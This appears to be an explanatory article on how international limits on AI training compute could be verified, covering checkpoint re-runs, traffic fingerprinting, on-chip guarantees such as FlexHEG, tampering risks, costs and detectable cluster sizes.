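To check how much training a developer did, inspectors could ask for copies of the model saved at intervals during training. They would repeat randomly chosen parts of the training on a computer they trusted and see whether the results matched. This could expose a false account of a declared run but would not reveal a run the developer had not declared, so inspectors would also need power meters or other sensors to confirm that the declared work accounted for all the time the chips were in use.

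*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the time and a digital fingerprint of all traffic entering or leaving a data centre, without storing the traffic itself. If inspectors later asked, the operator would have to show that the declared work matched those fingerprints. Inspectors would not have to trust the AI chips, but they would still need to check that the declared work was allowed.

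The main advantage of devices outside the chips is that they could be added to existing data centres. But Baker and colleagues warn that precise monitoring might require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip. Engineers would have to redesign some of the networking hardware around the chips to intercept all the data that passes between them. Cheaper systems would have larger margins of error, so a small undeclared run could go unnoticed.

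### Checks built into chips

In the most ambitious proposals, chips would produce evidence of their own use. In a design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitors the instructions and data that enter and leave the chip. It counts the FLOP and signs a record that inspectors can check without seeing the model. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip.

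Another design puts thousands of security circuits on the AI chip itself. Each circuit disables part of the chip unless its digital licence is regularly renewed. Ten thousand of these circuits, with about 40,000 transistors each, would use only 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. That figure may be too low, because protection against physical attacks would need more circuitry.

The cheapest option is to use the counters H100s already have for measuring their own activity. But Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them.

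Nobody has manufactured the FlexHEG design or the licence circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with them would take another four years to become widespread. Some parts of FlexHEG might work as additions to existing hardware, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will keep running for years with limited guarantees or none.

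Security features have often failed against much weaker opponents than a national government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. A state with a specialised laboratory could open and alter individual chips, although doing this to thousands would be impractical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore recommends designs that make tampering evident, with inspections to find it, instead of relying on designs that nobody can break. A hidden weakness introduced at the factory is more worrying than tampering with individual chips because it could affect every chip of that model.

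### What checking would cost

Inspections could expose the secrets that AI companies and governments guard most closely. For any training run above 10^22 FLOP, MIRI's draft requires the developer to give officials supervised access to all the training code and data. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices, but they could remember a useful technique.

Baker and colleagues suggest running the sensitive tests on a jointly secured computer. The inspecting country would supply and operate the equipment, and the inspected country would control everything that left the room. The computer might report only whether a model passed or failed. This would protect secrets much better than letting inspectors read the code, but engineers still have to build such a system and test it against serious attacks.

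Military data centres are harder to check. To make the agreement acceptable to armed forces and intelligence agencies, MIRI would allow lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring, but a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to do it at those sites.

Monitoring equipment also creates new ways to attack a data centre. A device that reads traffic between chips could help a spy steal a model. If chips need licences to run, a government that controls the licences or a hacker who steals the keys for issuing them could shut down data centres across a country. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce this danger. Even so, FlexHEG's designers think fully automatic enforcement on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty.

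Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture. For example, the licence circuits would have cryptographic keys built permanently into the chip, which would be a serious problem if a future quantum computer could break the encryption. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about five times that many AI chips.

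### Which limits could be checked now

Governments could use existing methods to check compliance with a limit on new chips' speed or efficiency if the countries with advanced chip factories let inspectors in. Checking how many chips those factories make would take more work but wouldn't require a scientific breakthrough.

How easily investigators could find a banned cluster depends on the size limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposals, including one to ban clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision) and another to ban those above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000). Investigators could probably find most clusters above either limit with satellites and sales records, unless a government worked hard to hide them. Satellites can't reliably find clusters near the much lower thresholds in the November 2026 American export rule and MIRI's draft, so officials would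 depend on registers, informants and inspections.

Inspectors could already enforce a complete halt to training in known data centres by having the chips switched off. Proving that a data centre never trained a large model would be much harder if it were still allowed to serve customers and train small ones. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), this could become possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort to build special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trusted. Checks built into the chips themselves would probably take at least six to eight years to develop and become widespread, which means 2032 at the earliest. In the pessimistic scenario of *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, such features will have become difficult to impose by about the same year, because more countries will have chip factories and training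 will run across scattered sites.
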